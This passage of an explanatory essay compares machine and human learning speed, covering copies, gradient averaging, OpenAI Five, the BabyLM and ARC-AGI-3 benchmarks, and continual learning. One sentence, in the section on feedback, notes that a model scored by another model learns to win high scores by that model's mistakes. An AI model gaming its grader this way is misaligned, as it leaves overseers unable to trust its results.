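The limits on efficient computation are less settled. Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly solve every case of some problems whose answers are easy to check, but nobody has proved it. Such limits usually concern the worst case, and approximate methods often do well in practice. Some supposed limits also turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture, held that no method can solve a certain basic logic problem in less than exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential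 Time Refutation*, 2026).

Most of the proven limits are so far removed from everyday problems that we can infer little from them about what an ASI could do. For example, Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether the known limits rule out curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

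## The case that machines can learn faster than people

How soon machines reach superintelligence depends partly on how fast they learn. Current models need far more examples than people do to pick up most skills, but they could still learn in less time if they process those examples quickly enough. Similarly, a student who needs fifty practice problems can finish before one who needs ten if she works through them fast enough.

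### Two factors in learning speed

Learning speed means improvement per unit of calendar time. It is the product of two factors:

learning speed = experience per unit of time × improvement per unit of experience

The second factor is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from each example. Suppose a chess pupil plays two games a day and gains one rating point per game, or two points a day. A program that gains only a hundredth of a point per game but plays 10,000 games a day gains 100 points a day, so it improves fifty times faster than she does.

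Biology limits people to one day's experience per day. A machine's limit depends on how many computers its owner can afford and on whether many copies can practise the task at once. A machine can therefore learn less than a person from each example and still learn faster overall, if it gets through enough examples.

Both factors can change. The pupil and the program both learn less from each game as they improve, and neither learns much from playing a very weak opponent. If the improvement per game falls to zero, playing more games doesn't help.

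### How fast people take in information

Reading is one of the quickest ways to learn from other people, but people read more slowly than is usually claimed. In *How many words do we read per minute*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The average for fiction is a little higher, at 260, because fiction has shorter words.

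Training can't raise these rates by much. Brysbaert cites a rough calculation that the eye takes in about seven letters each time it rests on the page and rests about four times a second, which comes to 280 words a minute. Brysbaert also cites a review of speed reading, which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that a person who reads two books a week for seventy years will read 7,280 books. Its most extreme example is the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed to have read 22,000.

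Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, looked for a general speed limit on human behaviour. They measured it in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Only choices that affect the result count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that this includes which key the typist presses but not slight differences in how hard, because those don't change the text.

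Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratory experiments, computer games and memory contests:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the computer game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
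| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates that human thought and action are limited to about 10 bits of information per second. It estimates that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much, and describes the gap as largely unexplained.

Faster fingers would not help much. In blindfolded cube solving, competitors take about as long to study the cube beforehand as to solve it, so their hands don't seem to be what limits their speed. A brain implant might not help either, because the study suggests that a brain connected directly to a computer would still communicate at 10 bits per second, according to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*.

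The exact figure is disputed. The table lists speech at 39 bits per second, but *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how predictable each word was in real English conversations and got about 13. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes an objection from two researchers, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, that the limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of a person's information. Their objection matters for learning tennis, but less for learning law or chemistry, where most of the material arrives as words, diagrams and worked problems.

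People may also absorb a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister respond by citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Even if the kittens' brains adapted completely, so that they expected lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But the direction of lines is a very simple fact about the world. Learning to recognise a few thousand faces must take many more bits, so the experiment doesn't establish how much people absorb this way.

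At 10 bits per second for sixteen waking hours a day, a person takes in about 17 billion bits, or roughly two gigabytes, in eighty years. That would fit on a cheap memory stick. Even if the true rate is five times higher, the total is only about ten gigabytes.

People also have to start again in every generation, because children aren't born knowing what their parents learned. A country that needs a thousand more surgeons has to train a thousand people, each of whom spends years learning much the same things. An experienced surgeon can describe only part of what she knows, and the rest is lost when she dies.

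### Speed, copies and replay

The gap between machines and people widens as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital intelligence that grow with available computation, and most of them let a machine gather more experience in a day.

One argument that machines can learn faster is their processing speed. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, according to Zheng and Meister, while a modern chip runs through more than a billion cycles a second. This doesn't make the chip hundreds of millions of times faster at thinking, because each cycle does only a small piece of arithmetic, a large language model needs billions of such operations to produce one token, and the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at the same time. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* cites an old estimate that the whole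 brain performs between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ logical operations per second.

A better reason to care about hardware speed is that customers can buy more of it, whereas employers can't make people think much faster by paying them more. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new AI models, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot sells a version of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model that runs two to three times faster for about twice the price.

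A developer who can't speed up one copy of a model can run more copies. A thousand copies that each practise for an hour gather a thousand hours of experience, and each can practise something different. A copy keeps everything the original learned, so the developer pays for the training only once, however many copies it runs. If a change to the training makes a model worse, its developers can also go back to a saved version, whereas a violinist who has picked up a bad habit has to unlearn it.

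Machines can also replay experience. A developer can store everything a model observed and did, then use it to train the same model again or a different one. People do something like this when they study recordings of old matches, but their own memories are partial and change over time.

Replay has a weakness when the learner must choose actions. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's experience may not reveal what caused what. For example, if a doctor gives a drug only to patients who look strong, and the records leave out how patients looked, a model that studies the records may conclude that the drug works when the treated patients would have recovered anyway. A model that chose the treatments itself, and sometimes withheld the drug, could discover this.

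### How copies pool what they learn

Copies would be much less useful if each one kept its lessons to itself. The usual way to combine them is data-parallel training, which works like this:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy processes a different batch of examples.
3. Each copy computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how the model's error would change if that weight went up slightly.
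4. The computers average all the gradients.
5. Every copy makes the same change to its weights, based on the average, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose four copies have each read a different page. For one particular weight, the first copy computes that an increase of 0.04 would reduce its error. The second computes an increase of 0.02, the third a decrease of 0.01, and the fourth an increase of 0.03. The average is an increase of 0.02, so all four copies raise the weight by 0.02. They do the same for billions of other weights. In symbols, with K copies:

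new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here g₁ is the first copy's gradient, g₂ is the second's, and so on. η is a small number that sets the step size. The minus sign is there because a gradient points towards more error.

If the batches are the same size, this average is the same, apart from rounding, as what a single computer would have calculated from all the examples. Each copy therefore ends up with the weights it would have had if it had processed all the examples, although it processed only its own batch. The copies are still identical, so they can repeat the process a second later.

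Averaging gradients across copies makes each step more accurate, but a thousand copies do not always learn a thousand times faster than one. If the errors in the gradients are independent, a hundred copies reduce the typical error by a factor of ten, and ten thousand reduce it by a factor of a hundred. With a more accurate direction, the developer can take larger steps and needs fewer of them. Once the direction is accurate enough, the experience of further copies adds little.

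### Hinton's argument about mortal and immortal knowledge

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this kind of sharing is why digital intelligence may overtake biological intelligence. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) starts from engineers' decision to separate software from hardware, so that any suitable machine can run the same program. This takes a lot of energy and requires precise manufacturing, but it makes the program "immortal", because its owner can always run it on another machine.

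Engineers could build learning machines from low-power analog parts and use a learning method that exploits the irregularities of each device. Such a machine could be very efficient, but its knowledge would work only on that device and would be lost when the device broke. Hinton calls this mortal computation and thinks brains work this way. One person's brain cells don't correspond one to one with another's, so what two people have learned can't be combined by averaging.

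A mortal machine can pass on what it knows only by having a younger one imitate its outputs. People call this education, which Hinton describes as "a slow and painful process". Identical digital models can skip it because thousands of them can each train on a different dataset and then average their weight changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

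In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. A person speaking at 39 bits per second would have to talk nonstop for about 800 years to convey that many. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of what the copies exchange is noise or repetition, so a trillion bits of weight changes hold less than a trillion bits of knowledge. But even if only one bit in a million were useful, the person would need about seven hours to convey as much as the copies share in a single exchange, and the copies make many thousands of exchanges.

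People also learn in parallel. About eight billion of them together gain eight billion years of experience every year, and they built science by sharing a little of it through speech and writing. It is therefore fairer to compare a fleet of copies with a whole profession than with one person. Hinton's point still holds, because when one doctor discovers something, every other doctor has to learn and remember it, while copies that train together all have it after the next update.

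Copies of today's models share what they learn during training but not in everyday use. Their weights are fixed while in use, so a million copies answering customers' questions learn nothing from one another unless the developer later trains on records of those conversations.

Machines can also learn by imitation, with much more information than a human pupil gets. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, and then trained one general model to imitate them all. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains, the general model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the specialists. While a human pupil hears only the word the teacher chose, the general model can learn from the probability that a specialist gives to every possible next token.

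The researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people benefit from being able to say and hear so little, because they have to build rich internal models of the world and of one another to communicate at all. A machine that can send and receive everything may never need to form such abstractions, so an enormous supply of experience might reduce how much it understands from that experience. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, though they think it is unclear whether that is enough.

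Hinton also says that digital intelligence may soon be much more intelligent than people. Sharing knowledge quickly is not enough for that, because a model can know thousands of times more facts than a historian and still reason worse about any one of them.

### 270,000 years of reading

*Kimi K2*, Moonshot's 2025 technical report on an earlier model, reports a pretraining corpus of 15.5 trillion tokens, which is more than 11 trillion words if a token is three-quarters of a word. A person who reads 238 words a minute for eight hours a day, with no days off, reads about 114,000 words a day, or 42 million a year. At that pace, reading the corpus would take more than 270,000 years, nearly as long as our species has existed.

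Developers pretrain large models in months. If a run takes three months, the model goes through text about a million times faster than a human reader. Smaller models take less time. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pretraining one took about 23 days on at most 512 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

Training corpora have grown since *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, which would take the same reader about 590,000 years to finish. DeepSeek and its competitors doubled the size of the corpus in about a year, while nobody has doubled human reading speed.

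These figures are rough, because part of each corpus is computer code or text in languages with a different ratio of words to tokens. They also cover only the first factor. A person learns much more from a page than a model does in training, and can learn to write a good letter from far fewer than 11 trillion words. A fair estimate of learning speed has to account for that advantage.

### A poor learner with 10,000 copies

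Suppose a machine needs 1,000 times as many examples as a person to learn a skill. If its owner runs 10,000 copies, each at ten times human pace, together they gather experience 100,000 times as fast as the person. Even with the extra examples it needs, the machine learns 100 times as fast, so a skill that takes a person ten years takes the machine about five weeks.

Everything depends on the number of copies and how fast they can practise:

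| Copies | Pace of each copy | Examples needed | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 times human | 1,000 times human | 100 times faster |
| 10,000 | Same as human | 1,000 times human | 10 times faster |
| 1,000 | Same as human | 1,000 times human | Equal |
| 10 | Same as human | 1,000 times human | 100 times slower |

The first row might describe a program practising in a fast simulator, and the last might describe ten robots learning to repair real engines, where no robot can turn a bolt much faster than a mechanic. Sample efficiency is the same in both rows.

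The calculation assumes that the ten-thousandth copy's experience adds as much learning as the first's. It often adds less, because the copies run into the same situations or because their average gradient is already accurate. If the combined experience is worth a tenth of its nominal amount, the machine in the first row learns ten times faster than a person, and if it is worth a hundredth, the two learn at the same speed.

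Whether a machine's extra practice is worthwhile also depends on its cost. Ten years of full-time practice is about 20,000 hours, so a machine that needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person needs 20 million hours. At one cent an hour, that costs $200,000, which is cheap for a skill the owner can copy without limit. At $10 an hour, it costs $200 million, which only a skill with a very large market would repay.

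### OpenAI Five

The best-documented early case is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the computer game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and no player can see the whole map. OpenAI Five started with random weights and used no recordings of human games. It played 80 percent of its games against itself and 20 percent against earlier versions of itself.

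In June 2018, OpenAI Five was playing 180 years' worth of Dota 2 games every day on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores (OpenAI, 2018). In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI (2019) put its total experience at about 45,000 years of play over ten months, or 250 years a day, but 45,000 years over ten months is only about 150 a day. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the likely explanation, which is that the system trained for 180 days in all, and restarts and returns to earlier versions took up the rest of the ten months.

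The 250 years of play a day came from running many games at once, not from running them fast. Each game ran at about half normal speed, because the developers found they could then run slightly more than twice as many. At that speed, 250 years of play a day means roughly 180,000 games in progress at any moment.

The system combined the copies' experience by averaging gradients. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs each processed 120 stretches of play, each 16 time steps long, so every update to the weights used 2,949,120 time steps. After every 32 updates, the system published new weights for the copies that were playing. Replicas of the same network controlled all five heroes on a team, so all five improved together.

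Comparing OpenAI Five with a person gives a rough estimate of the two factors. A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would have a little over four years of playing time. OpenAI Five had about 11,000 times as much, but it gathered that experience about 130,000 times as fast, so it reached professional level in about a twelfth of the calendar time.

The comparison favors the machine in some ways. OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game with 17 heroes to choose from, instead of the 117 available to human players. It followed hand-written rules for what to buy. It also received the positions and health of everything in view at once as numbers, while a person has to look around the screen and click. Still, it won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 public games, so its skill extended beyond one match against one team.

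More experience did not solve everything, though. Training hardly slowed when the developers went from 5 heroes to 18. When they tried up to 25, the system reached about the 95th percentile of players but was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match. The developers didn't know why, but they thought the network might have been too small or the new heroes might have needed more training to catch up.

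Copying also meant that the developers did not have to start training again whenever the publisher changed the game or they changed the network. They worked out methods, which they called "surgery", for moving what the old network had learned into a new one of a different size or with different inputs, and used them more than twenty times. One change to the game came eight days before the match against OG, and Berner and colleagues write that they could not have switched to the new version without carrying over the earlier training.

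### Where the argument applies

The argument applies only where many copies of a system can gather experience easily and at the same time. They can do this in Dota 2, chess, programming and formal mathematics because the whole task takes place inside a computer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". A good simulator can extend the argument to some physical tasks. The training system OpenAI used for Dota 2 also taught a robotic hand to turn a block, entirely in simulation, and the skill carried over to a real hand. But someone has to know enough about the world to build the simulator, and some experiments can't be sped up, such as a trial that follows patients for five years.

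It also needs a usable feedback signal. In one early experiment with a one-against-one version of Dota 2, OpenAI based the system's reward only on whether it won or lost. It learned about ten times more slowly than a system that was also rewarded during the game for things like kills, and it reached only semi-professional level. One result at the end of a long game gives little information about which of the thousands of moves were good. Pretraining is so effective partly because the text supplies the right answer for every token.

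Many important tasks give worse feedback than a game does. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and luck can decide the result. Ten thousand copies of an AI system could each write a strategy in an afternoon, but they would learn almost nothing from the strategies without a way to tell which were good.

If people score the machine's answers, human reading speed also limits how fast the machine can learn. A person needs about two minutes to read a 500-word answer, so reading a million of them would take about 35,000 hours, or more than seventeen years of full-time work, not counting any fact-checking. Another model can score the answers much faster, but the learner then gets better at whatever that model rewards, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

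## The objection that machines learn too little from each example

Critics of current AI focus on sample efficiency, the improvement a learner gets from each example, and people have long been well ahead on this measure. A program that plays 45,000 years of Dota 2 does not need to learn much from each game, but most work offers far less practice. A trainee lawyer may see thirty contracts of some unusual type in her first two years and handle them competently by the end. If a machine needed 30,000, running more copies wouldn't help, because nobody has written that many.

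### A child's hundred million words

Children learn their first language from fewer than 100 million words, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, which is roughly 25 trillion words, or about 250,000 times as many.

That ratio exaggerates the gap, because a large model also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. Children also learn from what they see, and LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through the eyes than the largest language models get from text. But children born blind learn to talk without needing thousands of times more speech, so vision can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

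The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on roughly as many words as a child encounters. Its main text track allows 100 million words, including transcribed speech and children's books, and a smaller one allows 10 million. The organisers test grammar, for example by checking whether a model gives "The cats annoy Tim" a higher probability than "The cats annoys Tim". They also test language understanding and how models generalise. On the combined score, the 2023 winner beat Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about two trillion tokens.

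These tests mostly concern language itself. A BabyLM model could not explain a tax rule or write a working program. A child-sized corpus therefore seems to be enough to learn much of grammar, while most of the trillions of words in a large corpus go towards other knowledge and skills.

The winner also went through its corpus hundreds of times, which no child does. In the second round, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and for 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the data. Many entrants tried giving the model easy text first, as parents do, but this rarely helped much.

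Rereading gets more from each example by using more computation. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimated how far this can go. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens, about one and a half childhoods of words, and let computation grow. With ordinary settings, extra passes and bigger models eventually worsened performance on new text because the models memorised their training text. A penalty on large weights, about thirty times stronger than usual, prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Extrapolating to unlimited computation, they estimated that the combined method would need about a fifth as much data as the standard one.

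A fivefold reduction in the data needed helps a company that is running out of text, but it is tiny next to a factor of 250,000. Genewein and colleagues suggest another way around the shortage, which is to train models on data the models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. That would give a model more examples without making it any better at learning from each one.

### What evolution supplied

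A common reply is that the child has a head start. A model starts with random weights, while a child starts with a brain that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described pretraining in an October 2025 interview as a crude kind of evolution. On this view, comparing a model's whole training with one childhood is unfair.

The AI researcher François Chollet accepts much of this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Drawing on developmental psychology, he argues that people can learn quickly because they are born with useful assumptions. Infants expect objects to be solid and to persist, and they expect agents to pursue goals. They also have a basic sense of space and small numbers. A child who already expects a ball to still exist when it rolls behind the sofa doesn't need thousands of examples to learn this.

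But Chollet also points out that evolution passes on information very slowly. It can record only facts that affect survival and stay the same for a long time, so people share most of their inborn knowledge with other primates, which cannot learn to write a contract. The genome also limits how much people can inherit. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, more than 2,500 times as much.

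So evolution can't have stored anything like the knowledge in a pretrained model, but it may have passed on a very good method of learning. That would explain why children need so few examples, but they would still be the better learners. Chollet similarly separates inborn knowledge, which he thinks a fair test should allow for, from inborn learning strategies, which he counts as part of intelligence.

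The genome also gives some reason to expect machines to catch up. If the instructions for building such an efficient learner fit into less than a gigabyte, there is a limit to how complicated the method can be, and engineers would need to find it, or something like it, only once.

### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they didn't know about in advance, the more intelligent one becomes more skilled. The definition also accounts for how much the new tasks differ from anything the system has met before. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, is roughly the theoretical limit of this kind of efficiency. A program that needs millions of games to play well has skill, but Chollet would attribute that skill to the amount of data its developers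 supplied rather than to the program's intelligence.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. The difference matters for superintelligence because a slow learner that eventually surpassed every human at every cognitive task would be an ASI under most definitions in use, but might not be very intelligent under Chollet's.

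ARC-AGI-3 tests Chollet's idea with a set of simple computer games. The games, described in the launch paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), use a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to work out what the objects are, what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that players could rely only on the basic assumptions that Chollet considers inborn.

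To score each level, the scorers divide the human baseline by the number of actions the machine took and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 percent on that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a machine that matches the baseline on the first four and fails the last scores 67 percent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so time spent thinking between moves doesn't affect the score.

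A score of 100 percent means matching the human baseline across all the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level comes from the middle player among those who finished it, such as the third best of five. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of the ten completed it, so people can solve every game. But the baseline leaves out anyone who got stuck, so an ordinary person would probably score below 100 percent.

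Scores rose quickly during 2026. The first table row comes from the launch paper, and the second from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The other rows come from The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *ARC Prize 2026* by Faisal (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Score with the standard setup |
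|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score, 100 percent, which it reached with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. In March, these games were good evidence that people learn unfamiliar tasks from far less experience than machines do, but by December they no longer were, at least for tasks that take a few minutes.

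It is less clear how much of the rise came from better learning. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind, and the model would then be less of a beginner than the human testers. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps most of the games private and quite unlike the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out.

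A few systems have attempted the earlier puzzles without any pretraining. One of them, CompressARC, trains a separate network on each puzzle, with no other data. ARC Prize reports that it solves between 20 and 34 percent of the first set of puzzles and about 4 percent of the harder second set. A neural network can evidently learn something from a handful of examples with no background knowledge, though not nearly as much as a person can.

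### Learning without changing the weights

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 learns the game in context, meaning from the text and images it has been given so far, while its weights stay fixed. If a prompt contains "sea → mer" and "bread → pain", followed by "milk →", a language model will probably continue with "lait", because the earlier pairs make French translation the most likely pattern. Pretraining rewards this ability, since a model that uses patterns from the first half of a document can better predict the second half.

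Models can learn much more than a word list this way. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes a test with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The researchers put a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences into the model's context. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Later work by Aycock and colleagues suggests that such models get most of the benefit from the example sentences and little from the grammatical explanations. Even so, the model learned to translate from one book's worth of material, which is far less than trillions of words.

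Pretraining made this possible, but a human adult who learns Kalamang from a book also relies on decades of earlier learning. For an employer who wants to know how quickly a worker will learn a new task, the number of examples the worker will need matters more than the number used in the past.

In-context learning is efficient partly because the model keeps so much detail about each token. Meta's Llama 3 70B holds about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for less than a hundredth of a byte per training token. The model can therefore draw on much more detail about text in its context than about text it saw in training.

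That detail takes up space. At Llama 3's rate, a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model itself. Newer designs compress the working memory, but it usually still grows as the context gets longer. A person who reads for eight hours a day gets through a million tokens in about a week, so a context of that size holds only a small fraction of what they would read over a career. Models also tend to use information less reliably when the context is very long.

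Developers get around this by having models write notes or summarise their own history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that kept GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning available and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Their system scored about 99 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. In both cases the improvement came from better memory and organisation, with no change to the weights.

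Many skills are hard to write down, unlike a rule such as "the blue block stops the red one." For example, someone can read an excellent description of how to ride a bicycle and still fall off.

### Patel and Sutton on learning from experience

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made this objection central to his case in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025). He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. They did acceptable work on the first day but, unlike a human assistant, didn't improve with practice. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away when she makes a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. No student would learn to play well this way, however good the instructions became.

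Patel thinks machines lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skill during use without losing what was learned before. He leaves open the possibility that they will gain it. In the same essay, he argues that an AI able to learn on the job could quickly become something like a superintelligence, because its copies could work in every part of the economy and pool what they learned.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. On Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, while animals such as squirrels learn by acting and seeing what happens, without labelled examples of correct behaviour. Sutton thinks a system without goals or feedback from the world has no way to tell whether it is right, and he doubts that adding experience afterwards can turn an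 imitator into a real learner.

Patel wasn't persuaded, and in an essay the following month he argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, since a model that has absorbed human knowledge has a much better starting point for trial and error. By December 2025, he expected continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning had, with early versions well short of human ability. He still saw it as a sign of weakness that AI companies were paying to train models in one office skill after another, since a good human trainee doesn't need a custom course for every program she uses.

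Sutton still holds his position. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, he presented Oak, a proposed design in which every part of the system keeps learning for as long as it runs.

The results from ARC-AGI-3 count against part of Sutton's argument. The games give no examples to imitate, and a player has to act to find out what the actions do. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, then used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves. A system that began by imitating text can apparently learn from the consequences of its actions. But the model is unchanged once the game is over and the context is cleared, so the results do not address the objection about continual learning.

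### Why the weights stay fixed

Companies have practical reasons not to let models learn from every conversation. One set of weights can serve thousands of users at once, which is much cheaper than keeping a separate version for each. Companies also test a model before releasing it, and those tests become less informative if the model changes every day. If all users shared a model that kept learning, it might reveal one customer's private information to another, or learn bad behavior from people who deliberately teach it.

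There is also a technical obstacle called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new loses much of what it knew. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other digits and then taught it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the first.

A model with only two weights shows how this happens. Its output is

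y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and both weights start at 0.

1. In the first lesson, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. Both weights affect the error equally, so gradient descent (repeated small changes that reduce the error) raises both to 1. The model now gives the right answer.
2. In the second lesson, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 0. Only w₁ affects the error, so gradient descent lowers it to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1.
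3. Given the first input again, the model now outputs 1 when it should output 2.

The weights 0 and 2 would have produced the correct answers for both lessons. Gradient descent didn't find them because the error in the second lesson contained no information about the first. In a large model, each weight contributes to a vast number of skills, so training only on new material can damage seemingly unrelated abilities.

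Mixing the lessons together solves the problem in this example, and pretraining avoids most forgetting by mixing all its material from the start. Replaying old examples alongside new ones also works, but developers must store a large sample of the old data and process it again whenever the model learns something. That may be fine for a weekly update, but it is a poor way to learn from one remark by a customer.

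Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, gave networks thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. Regularly resetting a small number of little-used units to random values largely prevented the decline.

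### Recent work on continual learning

Some recent methods reduce forgetting by changing fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a model that has a large bank of memory slots and consults only a few of them for each token. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on older questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they updated all the weights and 71 percent when they used a popular method that trains a small add-on. The model learned as many new facts with all three methods.

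The way a model is trained also affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on correct answers written by someone else. When both methods reached the same skill on a new task, reinforcement learning had done less damage to old skills. Their explanation is that in reinforcement learning the model practises on its own attempts, so it tends to settle on a solution close to what it already does.

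*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses in-context learning to produce a lasting change in the model. One copy of the model, the teacher, has a worked example in its context. A second copy gets the same task without the example, and training moves its answers towards the teacher's. The model gradually learns to do without the example what it could previously do only with it. In the experiments, one model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting noticeably worse at the earlier ones.

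Another approach is to have a model prepare its own study material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write out what followed from it, and train on what it had written. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. It answered 33.5 percent correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47 percent after training on its own notes, once it had learned which kinds of notes worked best. But as the researchers taught it more passages in sequence, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

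Most of these experiments used small models and a short series of lessons, so they are far from showing that an assistant could keep improving over a year in a job. But they make it hard to argue that neural networks cannot learn continually. A long-running system could also combine imperfect methods by keeping recent events in its context, storing older ones in notes, and updating its weights every week or month.

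### Where data are scarce

Copying can make up for a good deal of slow learning. Suppose a person takes two years to learn a job and a machine needs forty years' worth of experience. A company that hires 10,000 people pays for 20,000 years of training, while the machine's owner pays for forty years and copies the trained machine.

The machine still needs its forty years of experience. Twenty copies working in twenty offices could collect it in two years if the employers agreed to share their records and the owner could tell which work had gone well. The copies would also have to combine what they learned, and after months of separate training they may differ too much for a simple average to work. The owner could instead collect the records in one place and train a single model on them.

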